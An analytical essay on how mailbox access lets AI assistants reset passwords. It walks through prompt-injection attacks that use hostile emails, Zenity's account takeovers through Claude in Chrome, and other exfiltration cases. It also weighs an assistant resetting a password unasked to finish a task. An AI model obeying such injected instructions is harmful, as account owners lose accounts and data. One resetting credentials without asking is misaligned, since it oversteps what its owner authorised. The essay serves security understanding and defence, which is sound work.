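Suppose Alice has permission to read a file and Bob does not. If Alice sends Bob copies of the text, he can learn its contents without opening the file. Bob then has authority to read the file but no permission to. Anyone trying to keep the contents from him would have to know about Alice, who would not appear in a list of Bob's permissions.

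Miller and Shapiro also give the example of Solitaire, which needs to draw in its own window, respond to clicks and perhaps save a file. On common operating systems at the time, it ran with all the user's powers, so it could have searched the user's email and sold what it found on eBay without breaking any system rules.

An assistant that can read a mailbox and use a shop's website can take over the mailbox owner's account at that shop. It can request a password reset, read the reset token that the shop emails, and return the token to the shop, which lets in whoever returns it. The assistant can do this even though the owner only gave it permission to read email.

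Permission to read email gives this much authority because a reset token is only text. *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) discusses capabilities, which both identify a resource and give their holder the right to use it. Some operating systems, such as KeyKOS, keep capabilities apart from ordinary data, so a program can be allowed to read data without gaining any capabilities. In other systems, a capability is a string of bits, and any channel that carries data can also carry access. Email resets have the same weakness because a reset link is text in a mailbox, like a newsletter, and permission to read one normally covers the other.

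*Permission and Authority Revisited* (Drossopoulou, Noble and colleagues, 2016) later proposed formal definitions of both terms, with separate bounds for what a program can do now and what it might eventually be able to do. An assistant's authority can grow when its owner gives it another tool, even if its mail permissions stay the same.

### Ambient authority and the confused deputy

Miller and colleagues call authority "ambient" when a program uses it without selecting it. They compare this to a world where doors have no keys and open by themselves for any approved person who walks up. People there never have to choose a key, so they don't have to think about what each one is for.

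Miller and Shapiro compare two Unix commands that can copy a file. The command "cp" receives the names of two files and opens them itself, so it needs permission to open any file the user might name. With "cat", the user's shell can open the two files and hand them over, so "cat" doesn't need access to any others. Most mailbox assistants are more like "cp", because they have access to the whole mailbox even when the user asks for a summary of one thread.

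Such access can cause damage even when a program works as designed. Hardy's 1988 article *The Confused Deputy* tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. Tymshare's compiler, a program that turns code into a form the computer can run, had permission to write files in its own directory so that it could record usage statistics. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. One user gave the name of the company's billing file, which was in the same directory, and the compiler overwrote it.

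The user had no right to write to the billing file, but the compiler did. Hardy wrote that the compiler "serves two masters" and had no way to indicate whose authority applied to each file. Tymshare added a command for switching between the two, but some programs soon needed more than two. Hardy also noted that the code for debugging output was correct when its programmers wrote it and became wrong only when somebody gave the compiler the licence. An assistant that reads email can likewise become unsafe when its owner adds a browser.

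Miller and colleagues define a deputy as a program that manages authority from several sources, and a confused deputy as one that somebody has manipulated into misusing its authority. Security writers now apply the idea to AI systems. *Security Like It's 1977*, a blog post from the security company Semgrep, quotes a warning from the software company Red Hat that the programs connecting AI assistants to outside tools can become confused deputies.

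If an assistant treats the text of a stranger's email as an instruction, the outcome is similar to that with Hardy's compiler, because the stranger chooses the target and the assistant uses the mailbox owner's authority to reach it. The comparison isn't exact, because the user and the company at Tymshare each gave the compiler some authority, while the stranger gives the assistant only text.

### What an app can ask a mail provider for

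An app usually gets into a mailbox through OAuth, a standard that lets users give an app limited access to an account without handing over the password. Google calls each kind of access a scope, and Microsoft calls it a permission. The mail provider enforces the limits on its own servers, so an app with read-only access can't send mail, whatever its software tries to do. Nylas' *OAuth scopes for email explained*, from a company that sells email tools to developers, matches the first three rows below:

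| Power | Gmail scope | Microsoft permission |
|---|---|---|
| Read messages | gmail.readonly | Mail.Read |
| Send messages | gmail.send | Mail.Send |
| Change messages, for example by labelling them | gmail.modify | Mail.ReadWrite |
| Change mailbox settings | gmail.settings.basic | MailboxSettings.ReadWrite |

Google and Microsoft divide these powers differently. Google describes *gmail.modify* as permission to read, compose and send email, and excludes only permanent deletion that bypasses the trash. An app granted this permission so that it can label messages can therefore also send them. Microsoft has a separate permission for sending, and its description of *MailboxSettings.ReadWrite* explicitly excludes sending mail.

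Google classes the scope that only allows sending mail as "sensitive" and the scopes that allow reading a whole mailbox as "restricted", its strictest category. This order is right for password resets, because an app that can only send mail can't read the reset token. Users may still worry more about an app that can write in their name.

Some Gmail scopes are narrower. One lets an app see the labels and headers of messages but not the text, which would hide most reset tokens, but not a code in the subject line. Another lets a Gmail add-on view messages only when the user interacts with the add-on. Google lists no scope that lets an app read everything except security messages, so an assistant that searches the whole mailbox also gets the reset tokens.

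Microsoft warns developers to be careful with permissions that let an app grant itself more privileges, such as permission to manage administrators' roles. Permission to read email can also let an app gain more access, but it does so through other companies' password reset pages, which the mail provider doesn't control.

### What current assistants request

By autumn 2026, the leading assistants could do much more with a mailbox than read it:

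| Assistant and mailbox | Read | Send | Change messages | Change settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude with Gmail | Yes | Yes | Yes | Can create filters |
| ChatGPT with Gmail | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not part of gmail.modify |
| ChatGPT with Outlook | Yes | Yes | Yes | Requests the permission |
| Gemini Enterprise with Gmail | Yes | Yes | Yes | Can create and delete filters |

Anthropic let its assistant, Claude, read email before letting it send any. An earlier help page, *Using the Gmail and Google Calendar Integrations*, said Claude could not create or modify emails. 9to5Google later reported that Claude could send replies for users. Anthropic's *Gmail* page now lists 24 tools, including ones that forward messages, move them to the trash and create filters. An intruder with those powers could hide the warning emails that follow a password change.

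Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT connects two Google accounts, write access included* reported in August 2026 that OpenAI requests the gmail.modify permission for ChatGPT. TechRadar's *I sent an email without opening Gmail thanks to ChatGPT's new feature* described sending a message from inside the chat, although ChatGPT could not attach a file to it.

OpenAI's *Outlook Email and Calendar apps in ChatGPT* lists separate Microsoft permissions for reading, changing and sending mail and for changing mailbox settings. A workspace administrator also has to enable the actions in ChatGPT, so granting the permissions doesn't by itself make every action available. Some actions on the list are "upcoming", so an organisation can approve a permission before ChatGPT can use it. ChatGPT needs permission to read mailbox settings so it can give answers in the user's time zone.

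Gemini Enterprise is Google's assistant for businesses. According to Google, its Gmail connector uses the settings scope to create, list and delete filters, but the scope also covers other email settings. In all these cases the permission is wider than the feature that needs it. An assistant working as intended does only what its features require, but if its software changes or somebody else gets hold of its access, anything the permission allows becomes possible.

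Approval requests mostly apply to sending email. Anthropic's *Use Google Workspace connectors* says that Claude asks by default before it sends, replies to or forwards an email. In Auto mode it can do so without asking, unless an automated check flags the action as risky or the organisation requires approval. Organisations can also require approval for reading email, but the page does not describe this as the default. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* lists sending email and changing security settings among actions that may need additional review. Reading a password reset message is easier to overlook than sending an email, because it looks the same as reading any other message.

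### Connectors and logged-in browsers

Connectors give these assistants a fixed set of tools for a particular service. An assistant can also work in a web browser where the owner has already logged in, where it can see the same pages and click the same buttons as the owner.

An assistant with read-only access through a connector can't change the mailbox's settings. An assistant using a browser that is logged in to the mailbox can, except on any page where the provider asks for the password again. If the browser is also logged in to the owner's bank, shops and social networks, the assistant can use those accounts without a password reset. Each site recognises the browser automatically, so the assistant uses the owner's authority without selecting it, which is ambient authority in Miller and colleagues' sense.

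An assistant may have access through a connector and a browser session at the same time. Claude can edit Google documents in a pane beside the chat, and Anthropic says the pane needs its own Google session even if the user has set up the connector. Disconnecting the connector may therefore not end the browser session.

### Four assistants and one password reset

A mailbox permission lets an assistant read a reset token, but not request one or return it to the service's website. Here is how four kinds of assistant would fare at a site where an emailed token is enough:

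| Assistant | Can request the reset | Can read the token | Can return the token | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only, with no way to contact anyone but its user | No | Yes | No | Cannot complete a reset |
| Read and send | No | Yes | Only through an accomplice | Needs an accomplice |
| Send only | No | No | No | Cannot complete a reset |
| Read, with a browser | Yes | Yes | Yes | Can complete a reset alone |

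The same result fits in one formula. Let R mean that the assistant can read the mailbox, W that it can use websites, M that it can send mail, and H that it has an accomplice outside who can use websites. X is access to the account, for the assistant or its accomplice:

X ⇐ R ∧ (W ∨ (M ∧ H))

R stands outside the brackets because no route works without it. A read-only assistant has R but neither of the alternatives inside the brackets.

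If an accomplice requested a password reset, an assistant that can read the mailbox but can't send information out could read the reset token. It could show the token only to its user, who is probably the account's owner, and the user would have to pass it on to the accomplice.

Few assistants are this isolated. Anthropic offers connectors for Google Calendar and Google Drive as well as Gmail. With these, Claude can add people to a calendar event or share a file, and either could be used to pass a six-digit code to someone else even when sending email is disabled.

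An assistant that can only read and send email can't fill in a reset form, but it can forward the reset token to an accomplice who has requested one. The accomplice then sets a new password and takes over the account. The assistant corresponds to Alice in Miller and Shapiro's example, and the accomplice to Bob, who gains authority to read a message in a mailbox he has no permission to open.

The assistant might also email the service's support staff, posing as the account owner, and use old mail to answer their questions. Amft and colleagues found that some support teams remove a second factor for anyone who can write from the registered address. The assistant would still need an accomplice to log in to the account.

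An assistant that can only send mail can't read the reset token, so it can't complete an automated reset, even with an accomplice. It could still ask support staff to change the address on the account, and some might agree because the request came from the owner's mailbox. This route depends on a person making a mistake, so the formula doesn't cover it.

An assistant that can **read email and use a browser** can do everything that a customer who has forgotten a password can do to recover an account. The browser doesn't need to be logged in to the account, since anyone can open a reset page. Wang and colleagues found that email alone is enough at most major sites on their default settings, but at far fewer once the owner has turned on two-factor authentication. A site that checks for unfamiliar devices might flag a browser on a remote server, but wouldn't flag the owner's usual browser.

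The owner does not have to be present for any of this. OpenAI's *Google app for ChatGPT data controls FAQ* describes tasks that start when a connected Gmail account receives a new message that meets conditions on its sender or subject. People may use these tasks to file receipts, but one could also read a reset token before it expires.

Connecting more than one mailbox can give an assistant more authority. Since 28 August 2026, ChatGPT has accepted several Google accounts at once, so a personal and a work mailbox can appear in the same conversation. If one is the recovery address for the other, the assistant can read the reset messages for both. If it also has a browser, it might be able to reset a Google account's password and gain access to settings that the gmail.modify permission doesn't cover, though Google's account recovery checks could prevent this.

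Disconnecting the mailbox doesn't undo a completed password reset, and email content may remain in old chats. According to Notebookcheck, ChatGPT keeps existing chats and saved memories after a user disconnects a Google account. Anthropic stores the mail that Claude retrieves for as long as the user keeps the chat. A password or recovery key from an old email may still work, although an expired reset token won't.

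### Opening new accounts

An assistant with a mailbox and a browser can also register new accounts. Many sites check a new user only by emailing a confirmation link. The assistant can fill in the form, open the message and click the link, and the site then treats the mailbox's owner as its customer. An intruder used one of Onaolapo and colleagues' decoy mailboxes to register an account in much the same way.

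Letting an assistant open accounts can be useful. A person who asks it to book a table may expect it to open an account with the restaurant's booking service. But when it does, the assistant also agrees to terms in that person's name, and it may start a free trial that later costs money.

If an assistant opens a new account, the owner is less likely to notice than if it resets a password, because every existing login still works. The only sign may be a welcome message, which the assistant could file away, and an owner who doesn't know about the account won't know to close it. Sites that ask for a phone number or an identity document are harder for an assistant to join, unless it has access to those too.

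### Ability and conduct

An assistant that can reset a password may never do so unless its owner asks. The four-assistant test therefore shows what could happen, but not how likely it is.

Miller and Shapiro make a similar distinction. One can tell from permissions alone either that a program cannot gain some power or only that it might. To say more, one has to know how the programs behave. Permissions are enough to rule out a password reset by a read-only assistant that cannot reach anything outside the mailbox. An assistant with a browser might complete a reset, depending on how it behaves and whether strangers can influence it.

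An account owner may want an assistant to reset passwords. After a data breach, for example, they might ask it to change the passwords on thirty accounts, which is tedious by hand. They might also ask it to fetch a login code from their mail. An assistant that can only read mail can do this if the person enters the code, and one with a browser could enter it too. If the assistant also has the saved password, it holds both factors of a login that relies on emailed codes. These uses require the same permissions as an unwanted reset, so a mail provider can't use permission scopes to allow one and block the other.

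Cases are harder when the owner neither asked for a reset nor forbade one. Suppose the owner tells an assistant to download last year's electricity bills, and the saved password doesn't work. The page has a "Forgot password?" link, and the reset message would go to a mailbox the assistant can read. Resetting the password would let the assistant download the bills, but it might also lock out a partner who uses the same account, and the owner may not know the new password, so a considerate human assistant would probably ask first.

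An AI assistant that used its mailbox access to reset the password for a user's electricity account would not exceed any of its technical permissions. The mail provider would see an ordinary request to read a message, and the electricity company would see what looked like a customer who had forgotten a password. An approval request could stop the assistant, but only if the software classified the reset as risky. Anthropic warns that the check in Claude's Auto mode can miss risky actions, but does not say how often.

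A permission list shows what an assistant can do, but not how often it would reset a password unasked. A developer could measure that by giving an assistant a mailbox, a browser and a task blocked by a forgotten password, then counting how often it resets the password, asks first or gives up. Without the browser, the assistant couldn't complete a reset even if it tried. If it rarely reset the password without asking, that would be evidence about how it behaves when working for its owner on ordinary mail, but weaker evidence about how it behaves just after reading a stranger's message written to look like the owner's instructions.

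## How outsiders can steer an assistant to the reset message

In a talk published in August 2023, the programmer Simon Willison described an imaginary assistant called Marvin that summarises, answers and deletes its owner's email. A stranger sends the owner an email instructing Marvin to search for "password reset", forward any matching messages to the stranger, and then delete the forwarded copies and the email itself. When the owner asks for a summary of the latest mail, Marvin reads the stranger's email. If Marvin complies, the stranger gets the reset messages without logging in to the mailbox.

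Willison had used other versions that spring. In *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, Willison (2023) imagined an email asking the assistant, Marvin, to delete all the owner's mail. The Decoder's *ChatGPT could quickly become the weak link in cybersecurity* quoted another, in which the assistant forwards the three most interesting recent emails and then deletes them. The owner loses mail in those versions, but could also lose other accounts in the password reset version.

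Anyone who knows the address can request a new reset message, so the stranger doesn't have to rely on old ones. They can arrange for both the message with the instructions and the message with the token to arrive.

### Why an assistant might obey a stranger

In a prompt injection, a stranger places text in material that an AI system reads, and the system follows the instructions in that text. Willison, who coined the term but did not invent the technique, named it after SQL injection, an older attack in which a website passes a visitor's text to its database and the database runs part of that text as a command. Programmers know how to prevent SQL injection, but Willison said in 2023 that nobody had a convincing fix for prompt injection, and in 2025 he still knew of no fully reliable one.

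A language model receives the owner's request and the stranger's email as one continuous piece of text, and it can't reliably use the source of an instruction to decide whether it matters. Prompt injection exploits this weakness, and its victim is the user. Willison distinguishes it from jailbreaking, in which users try to get a model to break its own rules.

Email is especially exposed because anyone can write to an inbox. Instructions hidden on a web page reach the assistant only if it visits that page, but an email goes straight to an inbox the assistant regularly reads. Spam filters stop some malicious emails. The others may look harmless to the owner, since an email can contain text that software can read but that doesn't show on the screen. Engadget's *Claude can help manage your email inbox* warns that instructions hidden this way could get Claude to give away verification codes for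 other accounts.

The instructions can also resemble ordinary office work. *Anthropic's auto-clicking AI Chrome extension raises browser-hijacking concerns* reports that in one of Anthropic's tests, a hostile email told Claude to delete the user's messages for "mailbox hygiene". People ask assistants to tidy their mail, so a model can't refuse all such requests.

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, names three features that together let an attacker steal data through an assistant:

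- access to private data
- exposure to content that a stranger could have written
- a way to send information out

An assistant that can read a mailbox has the first two, and one that can also send email has all three. Willison illustrates this with a new version of the Marvin email, in which the stranger claims that Simon wants his password reset emails forwarded and ends by praising the assistant's work.

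### From a hostile email to a stolen account

The trifecta describes an assistant's set-up. For a particular attack to succeed, four things have to happen:

1. The assistant reads the stranger's text while working for the owner.
2. It follows the instructions in that text.
3. It finds a reset token, or another emailed code or link that opens an account.
4. The token reaches the stranger, or the assistant uses it for them, before it expires.

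The service must also let someone reset a password with only an emailed token, as most of the sites Wang and colleagues tested did on their default settings.

Let r be the chance that the assistant reads the text. Let o be the chance that it then obeys, f the chance that it then finds a token, and u the chance that somebody uses the token in time. The chance of getting a usable token is

r × o × f × u

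If any of the four is zero, the attack fails. Most published tests measure only o, so they don't measure the chance of losing an account.

Finding the token is usually easy, because the stranger requested it and knows which company sent it. Timing is harder, because the stranger doesn't normally know when the owner will next ask for a summary, and the token may expire first. An assistant that starts automatically when mail arrives removes most of that delay. The stranger can also wait for a sign that the assistant has obeyed before requesting the token.

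### The Claude in Chrome takeovers

Zenity Labs' *Claude in Chrome*, published in August 2026, describes an attack in which researchers completed all of these steps. Claude in Chrome is a browser extension that lets Anthropic's assistant read and operate web pages in the user's own browser. The browser was already logged in to Gmail, so the assistant did not need a Gmail connector.

The researchers sent an email to a mailbox they had set up as the victim's. To a human reader it looked like a friendly invitation to coffee, but it also contained instructions meant for Claude. When the user asked Claude to summarise the latest emails, Claude provided the summary but also followed the instructions and ran the researchers' code in the browser. That code used the browser's Gmail login to read the mailbox and sent what it found to the researchers.

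One mistake by Claude was enough for the attack to work, because ordinary code then read the mail without Claude having to agree to each step.

The researchers then took over accounts at three services, using a different kind of token at each:

| Service | What arrived by email | What it did | What the researchers gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slack | A sign-in code | Logged in without a password | The user's messages and identity at work |
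| X | A confirmation code | Completed a password reset | A logged-in session |
| Claude.ai | A magic link | Logged in without a password | Past chats, uploaded files and connected services |

Only the takeover at X used a password reset. At Slack and Claude.ai, the researchers used the emailed login those services offer to everyone, so the attack would have worked even if neither service had a "Forgot password?" page.

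In the Slack attack, the researchers avoided the timing problem by requesting the sign-in code only after Claude had read the hostile email. A second copy of Claude, running on the researchers' server, filled in the sign-in page. The script in the victim's browser waited for Slack's message and sent the sign-in code back. Blocking the assistant from sending email would not have stopped this, because the sign-in code left through the browser.

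As Zenity Labs describes them, none of the three takeovers involved a second factor kept outside the mailbox. Requiring a code from an authenticator app would probably have stopped the attack on any account that did so, though it would not have protected the mail itself.

The Claude.ai takeover could also give the attacker another way into the mailbox, because the account gave access to any services the user had connected to it, such as Gmail and Google Drive. The attacker might therefore still be reading the user's mail through the connector after the user had discovered the attack and removed the browser extension.

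In another version of the attack, the researchers used the hostile email to share everything in the victim's Google Drive with their own account. Like a forgotten forwarding rule, that access would continue after the victim changed their password.

Zenity Labs reports that Claude in Chrome could run the code even in the mode in which it asked the user before acting. For the Google Drive attack, the user had to approve a plan, but the plan looked like a reasonable way to do what they had asked, so the approval request offered little protection.

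### Anthropic's response and later changes

Zenity Labs first reported the problem to Anthropic on 27 December 2025 through HackerOne, a company that handles security reports for other firms. It sent a second report, which included the account takeovers, on 12 January 2026. HackerOne closed the second report the next day as a duplicate. On 27 January, Anthropic ruled the second report ineligible for its disclosure programme, and the first report was closed as "informative", a label that generally means no fix is planned.

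In August, Zenity Labs wrote that the weaknesses "persist to this day", and SecurityWeek's *Zero-Click AI Browser Hacking* also described them as unpatched. SecurityWeek was reporting on Zenity's posts, so its article does not independently confirm that the attack still worked.

Anthropic then added a further check to the extension. According to Clubic's *Sur Chrome, Claude Cowork peut désormais lire et interagir avec vos onglets*, a separate system compares sensitive actions, such as submitting a form or sending a message, with the user's original request and blocks those that don't match. Clubic's examples don't include running code, but @IT's *Claudeがブラウザを自律操作する「Claude in Chrome」一般提供 プロンプトインジェクションをどう防ぐ？*, a Japanese report on the extension's general release on 26 August, says that the system checks each action before it runs. Such a check could have caught the attack, since a person who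 wants an email summary hasn't asked for code from an unknown website, though neither report establishes that the system would catch it.

The release also changed who approves Claude's actions. Users previously approved each one, but Claude can now go ahead with any that an AI system classifies as safe, unless the user turns this off. This may be better than having a tired person click "yes", but it relies on one AI system to catch another's mistakes.

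Zenity sells security products for AI agents, so it benefits when companies worry about these attacks. CTech, an Israeli technology news site, reported that Zenity had announced $125 million in new funding that same week. These interests are a reason to be cautious about Zenity's broader warnings. Its account of the attack is more credible, because it is detailed enough for Anthropic to contest, and Anthropic apparently disputed whether the report qualified but not what the researchers had done.

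Other companies besides Anthropic were affected. Notebookcheck's *Claude, Gemini, Comet* describes attacks on five AI browsers and extensions that Zenity presented at the Black Hat security conference. In one, a calendar invitation caused Perplexity's Comet browser to send the attacker the contents of an unlocked password manager and lock the user out. An attacker with those passwords might not need the mailbox to get into most accounts. Some companies issued patches, while others said their products were working as intended. Perplexity blocked Comet's access to local files, but Zenity got around the fix twice.

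### Attacks that leaked mail but took no accounts

Heinzelmann and Port, of the German security company ERNW, came close to the same result a year earlier with Shortwave, an email program that adds an AI assistant to a Gmail account. Their *Vulnerability Disclosure* describes several failed attempts and then a very simple one that worked, a visible request for the assistant to include a harmless word in its summary. Heinzelmann and Port then hid their instructions and asked for more.

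In separate tests, researchers had the assistant look for an email from the address Google uses for account messages and one from Instagram's security address. A reset token might arrive in such an email. The assistant put the email's contents into a link, and the researchers received them if the user clicked it. With web browsing turned on, the assistant could send the contents by itself.

The hostile email could work without the user opening it. It had to get past Google's spam filter and be in the inbox when the user pressed a button such as "Find urgent emails". The button made the assistant read many messages at once, so it was much more likely to read the hostile one.

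The researchers also made the attack last by having the assistant save an instruction in its memory, the notes it keeps about a user between conversations. The instruction made the assistant visit a web page at the start of each conversation, and the researchers could change that page at any time. Deleting the original email would not have removed the saved instruction.

Heinzelmann and Port did not request a password reset or enter anyone's account. Their attack was limited because Shortwave left web browsing off by default and asked for confirmation before opening a page, although users could switch the confirmation off. The same hostile email also did not always produce the same result. After they reported the problem in July 2025, Shortwave began showing users what the assistant saved to memory and warning them about links. It also restricted web browsing to paying customers, a change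 the researchers had not retested when they published in September.

The ShadowLeak attack, which Xcitium's *Critical Zero-Click Prompt-Injection Flaw Discovered in Claude Chrome Extension* credits to the security company Radware, used ChatGPT's Deep Research feature. Deep Research carries out long searches, including in a connected Gmail account. *Shadow Leak shows how ChatGPT agents can exfiltrate Gmail data* (2025) reports that a hidden instruction made Deep Research look for personnel emails and personal details and send them to the attackers. This could happen on OpenAI's servers, where security software on the owner's computer or office network would be unlikely to notice it.

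*Superhuman AI Exfiltrates Emails* (Willison, January 2026) describes a similar leak from another AI email program. When a user asked Superhuman to summarise recent mail, one hostile message led it to submit the contents of dozens of other emails, including financial, legal and medical ones, to an attacker's online form. Superhuman had let its assistant's answers load images from a Google address that also hosts forms, so loading an "image" could submit data to a form. The company treated the problem as urgent and fixed it.

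In these cases, the data left through a link, a web page or an image. None of the reports describes the assistant sending an ordinary email, so turning off an assistant's permission to send mail may block only the most obvious route.

None of these attacks shows that the assistant could have taken over an account, but an assistant that can leak dozens of confidential emails could presumably leak one containing a six-digit code. The main obstacle would have been time, because a reset token, unlike a medical letter, may become useless to a thief within an hour.

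The Hacker News' *Researchers Say Claude for Chrome Flaw Lets Rogue Extensions Trigger Gmail Reads* (2026) described a flaw, reported in July, that let another browser extension imitate a user's click and start one of nine fixed tasks in Claude's extension, including one that read Gmail. The other extension could not write its own instructions, because Anthropic had removed that option in May. By default, the user had to approve the task before Claude read anything, but if they had chosen "Act without asking", the task ran immediately.

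On its own, the flaw only started a mail-reading task. It matters here because the sender of a hostile email otherwise has to wait for the owner to ask the assistant to read it. The security company Manifold rated the flaw 7.7 out of 10 with approval on and 9.6 with it off. Anthropic had not released a patch by 14 July. Clubic described the check that Anthropic added in August as a response to the problem.

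### How often the attacks work

When Anthropic first tested its browser extension in 2025, it tried 123 cases covering 29 kinds of attack, and 23.6% succeeded against Claude without added protection. In *Piloting Claude for Chrome*, Willison (2025) repeated his expectation that such extensions were "fatally flawed" and could not be made safe.

The newest figures come from the August 2026 release. Anthropic had stopped using an older test because its current models resisted every attack in it, even without added protection. Professional attackers wrote a harder set of 129 scenarios, and Anthropic ran each one ten times against each combination of model and protection. It used two kinds of protection. "Probes" scan incoming text for signs of an attack and warn the model, while the action check compares what the model is about to do with what the user asked for. @IT gives these results:

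| Model | Added protection | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | None | 17.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Probes | 16.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | None | 3.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Probes and action check | 0.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, Opus 5 and Mythos 5 | Probes and action check | 0% |

Punto Informatico's *Claude Cowork ha un browser dedicato su desktop* also reports the figures in the last two rows.

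Opus 4.5 with probes was the strongest protection available in November 2025, a month before Zenity Labs sent its first report. About one in six of the later attacks would have succeeded against it, so Zenity's success at that time is not surprising and doesn't conflict with the much better results for newer models.

The percentages without added protection cover only attacks that reached the model, so they estimate o, the chance that the assistant obeys after reading the text. A stranger could also try more than once. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

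1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

At Opus 5's unprotected rate of 3.8%, an attacker who sent 20 hostile emails would have a 54% chance of succeeding at least once. At a rate of 0.3%, the chance would be about 6%.

Real attempts may not be independent. An average of 3.8% could mean that every attack works occasionally, or that about five of the 129 scenarios work every time and the rest never do. In the second case, sending the same attack 20 times would not help, because it would either work the first time or never work. We can't tell from the averages which is closer to the truth.

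A result of zero also doesn't prove that the true success rate is zero. As a rule of thumb, if n independent attempts all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3/n. With 129 scenarios run ten times each, that is 3/1,290, or about 0.2%. If the ten runs of a scenario nearly always have the same outcome, there are effectively only 129 independent attempts, and the limit rises to about 2.3%. Both limits would be somewhat higher if some attacks never reached the model.

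A larger reason to be careful with these numbers is that the attackers wrote the scenarios against Claude Opus 4.7, so newer models faced attacks designed for an older one. A determined attacker would study the current version, as Zenity Labs did, and keep adjusting the email until it worked. Anthropic also ran the test on its own product. It says that attack methods keep changing, and that the few successful attacks, which it checked by hand, were all of low severity.

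Even so, a fall from about 17% to nearly zero in under a year is a real improvement. These figures are for Claude's browser extension with all its protections on, and other companies' assistants could do much better or worse.

In an informal public test, Fernando Irarrázaval invited strangers to email an assistant he had built with OpenClaw, an open-source program, and try to make it reveal a secret. Nobody succeeded in 6,000 attempts, according to Willison's *What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant*. The assistant ran on Claude Opus 4.6 and had a short set of rules, including one against revealing credentials because of an email.

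In some ways, the test was easier for the assistant than a real attack would be. In an online discussion that Irarrázaval joined as cuchoi (2026), one commenter noted that the assistant saw many hostile emails at a time, so the clumsy ones could have made it more suspicious of the subtle ones. A real target might receive one hostile email among fifty ordinary ones. The assistant's rules also named the secret it was protecting, whereas owners may well want their assistant to find and pass on a login code.

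### Whether it has happened outside a test

People who use mailbox assistants can fairly reply that these attacks were all demonstrations. In *Agentic Email* (February 2026), the software writer Martin Fowler singled out password resets as a reason to worry about giving an AI system access to email. But he also acknowledged that he had heard of no major security failures from it so far, and that he might be alarmist.

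The newest evidence is similar but narrower. OECD's *Anthropic's Claude AI Gains Autonomous Gmail Email Sending, Raising Potential Risks* (August 2026) noted that nobody had reported an actual incident involving Claude's new ability to send email without approval. The feature was new, so there had been little time for incidents to occur. The text is also an AI-generated summary in a database of AI incidents, not the result of an investigation.

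The same database can also overstate harm. OECD's *Critical Security Flaws in AI-Powered Browsers Enable Zero-Click Attacks and Data Breaches* (2026) describes Zenity's findings as "causing significant harm to users' privacy and property". The reports of Zenity's talk describe researchers demonstrating attacks but do not identify any customer who lost money or an account.

The lack of reported losses is some evidence that these attacks are still uncommon. If criminals were emptying many accounts this way, some victims would probably have worked out how, and security companies would have been eager to publicise it. Criminals may also have little reason to try this while fake login pages still work.

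It is weaker evidence that the attacks are too difficult. In *Moltbook is the most interesting place on the internet right now*, Willison (2026) picked personal assistants like OpenClaw as the software "most likely to result in a Challenger disaster". The Challenger space shuttle broke up in 1986 because of a fault that had appeared on earlier flights without destroying the shuttle. Each safe return had made the fault seem more acceptable, although it was no less dangerous.

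Some attacks may also have gone unrecognised, since neither the mail provider nor the other service would see anything unusual. The best evidence would be the hostile message itself, but an assistant with permission to delete mail could have moved it to the trash. An owner who later found a stranger in their Slack account might reasonably blame a stolen password and not check the trash.

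## Measures that break the link, and what they cost

To get into an account through a mailbox, an attacker has to request a reset, read the token, submit it to the service and sign in before the owner reacts. Services, mail providers, developers of AI assistants and mailbox owners can each block some of these steps. Nearly every measure also makes it harder for people to recover their own accounts.

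### Asking for two kinds of proof

A service can't tell who is reading the mail it sends, so Rao and colleagues advise services not to assume that the recovery address is still under the owner's control. They recommend this procedure:

1. The user asks to recover the account.
2. The user returns a token sent to one registered method, such as an email address.
3. The user supplies a second factor, such as a code from an authenticator app.
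4. The user sets a new password, and the old one stops working.
5. The service ends all open sessions and forgets the devices it used to trust.
6. The service prompts the user to review the account's security settings.

The third step breaks the link with the mailbox. If P is a valid password, E an emailed token and A a code from the app, the reset rule changes from P ⇐ E to

P ⇐ E ∧ A

When a service requires the second factor before a password reset, someone who controls only the mailbox cannot change the password. They also cannot lock the owner out temporarily, as they could if the service asked for the second factor only at login.

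Rao and colleagues want the service to check both proofs in a single operation, because an intruder could exploit a gap between two checks. They also say that only a successful recovery should end open sessions. If a request alone ended them, a stranger could keep logging the owner out by typing in the owner's email address.

The procedure is hardest on people who have lost their second factor. To make that less likely, Rao and colleagues want new users to register and verify at least two methods of different types, any of which they could later use for login or recovery. This slows sign-up, and a shop that expects to see a customer only once may not think it worthwhile. To shorten sign-up, they suggest letting users add the second method later, with reminders and restricted use of the account until they do.

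NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) contain similar rules. NIST, the US standards agency, writes them for federal systems, so a shop or social network doesn't have to follow them. They recognise four ways to recover an account:

- **Saved recovery codes**, which the service issues at sign-up and the user keeps offline, for example on paper.
- **Issued recovery codes**, which the service sends on request to a registered email address, phone number or postal address.
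- **Recovery contacts**, trusted people who receive a code and pass it on to the user.
- **Repeated identity proofing**, in which the user goes through the service's original identity check again.

The amount of proof the service must ask for depends on the account. If signing in takes only one factor and the service has never checked the user's identity, one code is enough, and the service may email it. An ordinary emailed reset can therefore comply with the guidelines.

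To recover an account with two-factor authentication, the user must supply two codes obtained by different methods, supply one code plus a factor that still works, or repeat the identity check. Emailed and texted codes both count as "issued" codes, so using one of each apparently would not qualify. This seems sensible because Jin and colleagues showed that text messages could also give access to the mailbox.

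If a service lets users who have lost their phone recover an account with their password and an emailed code, a thief who has the password and controls the mailbox can do the same. The phone requirement still protects the account against someone who controls only the mailbox.

NIST lets an emailed code last up to 24 hours, compared with 10 minutes for a texted one. The 24-hour limit is much stricter than the week some websites allow, but it still gives an intruder most of a day to use the code. NIST forbids emailing the codes that connect a new device to an account.

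### Warnings and delays

A warning sent only to the mailbox does little good if the intruder reads it first. NIST therefore requires services to support at least two notification addresses and to report every account recovery to all of them except postal addresses. If the only non-postal address is the one that received the recovery code, the service must also send a letter.

An intruder in the email inbox can't delete a postal letter, but the letter may take days to arrive. By then the intruder could have read everything in the account, so the letter may only help the owner limit the damage.

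*Account Recovery (v3)* (Saxe, 2021), a guide for people who design login systems, recommends sending warnings through every channel the user has agreed to. When somebody changes an account's email address, the service should also write to the old address so that the owner can reverse a fraudulent change. However, the owner may be changing the address because an ex-partner can read the old mailbox. If a click in that mailbox can reverse the change, the ex-partner can keep the old address in place.

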